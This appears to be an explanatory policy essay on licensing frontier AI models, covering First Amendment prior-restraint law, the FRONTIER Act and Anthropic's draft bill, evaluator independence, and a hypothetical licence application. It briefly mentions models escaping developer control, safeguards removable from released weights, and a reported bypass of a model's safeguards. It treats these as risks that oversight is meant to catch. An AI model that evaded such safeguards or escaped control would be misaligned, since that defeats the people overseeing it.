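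The Supreme Court let states keep licensing films, with three safeguards. The licensing board had to grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. It could hold the film back only briefly while a judge decided, and the judge had to decide promptly. The board also had to prove that the Constitution did not protect the film. Under such rules, the New York Fed could not have left TNB without a decision for six years.

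Whether these rules apply to model weights depends partly on whether weights are speech. An article in Lawfare recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused. A federal district court ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed and found that the export rules lacked the safeguards required by *Freedman*. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent, and the government then relaxed its rules.

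People can read source code, but nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of weights. One Lawfare article argues that language models still have a strong claim to First Amendment protection because they are models of expressive activity. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a more moderate position. If ChatGPT says that Paul was the best Beatle, it argues, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so the answer is not obviously a message from any human. But it accepts that some laws on AI models could violate the First Amendment.

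Even if weights are speech, *Freedman* might not apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago did not need these safeguards for park event permits, because the city was not judging what anyone said. A government could argue that it restricts a model for its ability to break into computers, not for the ideas it expresses. That argument would be weaker if officials also tested the model's political opinions, as Chinese officials do.

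*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unsettled whether model weights are speech. Quick decisions and quick court review make sense either way. They should reduce safety only slightly if the model stays restricted while the judge considers the case and the agency has enough staff to test the model in time.

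The burden of proof is harder to carry over from film censorship to AI. A censor can watch a film in two hours and point to the offending scene, but evaluators may have good reason to fear a new model without being able to prove that it would help someone build a weapon. If the developer won every doubtful case, it could release the weights before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. As a compromise, the government could first present specific evidence of danger, such as test results, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards address it. The system could also require less evidence for a two-week pause than for a lasting refusal.

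### Two proposals in Congress

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A second proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published on 16 October. Neither proposal would require a lab to get a licence before releasing a model. They differ mainly in who checks the evaluators and how the government can stop a dangerous model.

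| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators need a licence? | Yes, to assess the largest developers | No, they only register |
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What danger is required? | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same numbers |
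| When does a court get involved? | After a final order, which may come 45 days after the model is stopped | Before the government can block the model |
| Does the court defer to the department? | Largely | No |
| Can officials set stricter standards later? | Yes | No |

The FRONTIER Act puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on its risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must use a licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying duties to spending spares smaller companies needless red tape.

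This would reduce the fixed cost of compliance for entrants, but spending is only a rough guide to danger. At the rental prices used earlier for H200 chips, 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $100 million. If computing prices kept halving every two years, the cost would fall to $25 million in four years. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. They could therefore exempt small labs as computing became cheaper, but they could not extend the law to a lab that had learned to build an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations. The emergency power would not cover that lab either, because it applies only to models above the threshold.

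The emergency power is close to the kind of stop and review that AI needs. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order that takes effect at once. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request. At the hearing, the government must present its evidence and prove that the evidence is adequate. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most unless the Secretary issues a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs new findings for each renewal.

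The bill's weakness is that it delays court review. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. The government lifted its June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 after 18 days, so an order of that length could end before any judge had examined it. The official who runs the hearing may also work for the Secretary who issued the order. Congress could let a court review a provisional order after, say, ten days without much risk to the public. Under the bill, suing over a final order does not suspend it, and the same rule could keep a model off the market during review of a provisional order.

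The bill would still improve on the government's conduct in June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that officials had no standard process for checking the report about Fable 5. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to describe the danger, give its basis and state the conditions for lifting the order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), federal officials could restrict a frontier model for an imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. They could no longer use export controls for this purpose.

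Anthropic's draft gives the developer more protection. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and that it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

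*Freedman* does not require this much, because it lets officials briefly hold back a film while a court decides. If the Commerce Department could not pause a model during the case, a developer could release the weights before the judge ruled. Anthropic had reason to want strong protection after the government forced it to withdraw two models without publishing its reasons. But the protection would also cover a less careful company. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

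Both proposals require the danger to be imminent, which fits hosted models better than open weights. Suppose a model's weights would let someone build a biological weapon after two years of work. The danger might not count as imminent on the day of release, but the government would have no later chance to withdraw the weights. For an irreversible release, the legal test could instead be how likely and how severe the harm would be, whenever it might occur.

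OpenAI has published its own plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as putting recent state safety laws into federal law, overriding the states and strengthening the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rasser would create a separate review agency by law, with its own emergency powers and protections against capture. He answers the worry about capture by pointing to June, when officials acted on one company's private claims about another company's product. A new agency could still come to favour incumbents, but it would be easier to hold to published criteria and deadlines than officials deciding in private.

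### Private evaluators

A private certifier can add expertise that the government lacks, but it may want to please the companies that hire it. Under Anthropic's draft, a lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but the lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, Hashim reports.

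The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. They must send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. Verifiers lose their licence if models they have checked lack adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer ignored their advice. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that reputation will also keep verifiers honest, because no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer may be happy with one known for being lenient. The threat of losing a licence is more convincing, though it works only if someone discovers the mistake.

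The largest developers would still choose their own verifiers. The government could remove this conflict of interest by assigning verifiers and paying them from a fund that all large labs contribute to. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. This may encourage cautious firms to become verifiers, but it weakens one reason to do the work well.

Licensing verifiers could create a new group of incumbents, as the SEC did when it recognised only a few credit-rating agencies. A new verifier would need a track record to win clients, but could only build one by working for clients. The bill requires an annual government report on barriers to entry in the verification market. Officials could also help a new verifier build a record by licensing it to do part of an assessment under an established verifier, which the bill's subcontracting rules seem to allow.

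Some labs have already given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

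METR has shown some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would probably not have published that.

The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding that information could improve safety by slowing a reckless lab, but it could also protect Anthropic from competition, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing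 the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could read a verifier's full report and would have 30 days to review a disputed redaction.

Embedded evaluators could also give incumbents an advantage. If officials came to trust only models that METR had studied from the inside, a new lab would need help from people already busy at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially useful to a small lab because a different evaluator can run them without spending months inside the company.

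### How one application could work

A hypothetical lab has 40 employees and spends $2 million a month. It has trained a model that helps software companies find security flaws, and it wants to host the model now and release the weights later. This example combines the safeguards that seem most suitable for AI, and the time limits below are illustrative.

| Day | What happens | Where safety staff can say no |
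|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab submits its safety plan and its scores on public practice tasks | |
| 5 | The agency accepts the application or lists everything that is missing | They can return an incomplete application |
| 6–25 | An evaluator chosen by the agency runs secret tests | They can order more tests if a result is close or suspicious |
| 30 | The agency decides whether to allow limited hosting and gives written reasons | They can refuse |
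| 31–120 | The lab serves up to 10,000 vetted customers and reports misuse | They can stop the model immediately |
| 120 | The agency decides separately on full hosting and on the weights | They can refuse either or both |
| 130 | The lab appeals against a refusal | The refusal stays in force |
| 151 | A panel with no ties to the lab or its rivals decides the appeal | The panel can uphold the refusal |

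The published threshold is 50 out of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 30 with its safeguards on and 56 with them off. The lab can keep the safeguards on while it hosts the model, but anyone who downloaded the weights could remove them. On day 30 the agency therefore grants a provisional licence for hosting only.

If the agency missed the deadline, the application would go to the head of the agency, who would have five days to decide, and the lab would get its fee back. The model would not be approved automatically. If there was still no decision, the lab could ask a court to order one. The agency would also publish each application's date, model type and decision, so that outsiders could see whether small labs waited longer than large ones.

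On day 70 a larger competitor reports a way around the safeguards. The agency's safety staff stop the model that afternoon and send the lab their reasons within two days. They also try the same technique on other companies' models, including the competitor's, and would restrict any that posed the same danger. The lab adds a filter. The agency has to justify the stop at a hearing on day 80, and the model returns on day 82.

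If each customer pays $50 a month, the lab earns about $1.3 million under the provisional licence, allowing for the 12 days its model was off. That covers about a sixth of the $8 million it spends in the first 120 days. It still needs investors, but it can show them paying customers and a date for the final decision. A longer provisional period could be much harder on the lab, especially if the cap did not rise as the lab proved it could prevent misuse.

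On day 120 the agency grants the full hosting licence but refuses to let the lab release the weights, citing the score of 56 without safeguards. The lab appeals, arguing that the choice of questions happened to inflate the score. The panel orders another 300 tasks, and the model solves 171. Its total is now 227 out of 400, or about 57%, so the panel upholds the refusal. The lab can still go to court, where the agency must defend its evidence, but the weights stay private in the meantime. The lab can also reapply if it finds a way to remove the dangerous ability from the weights.
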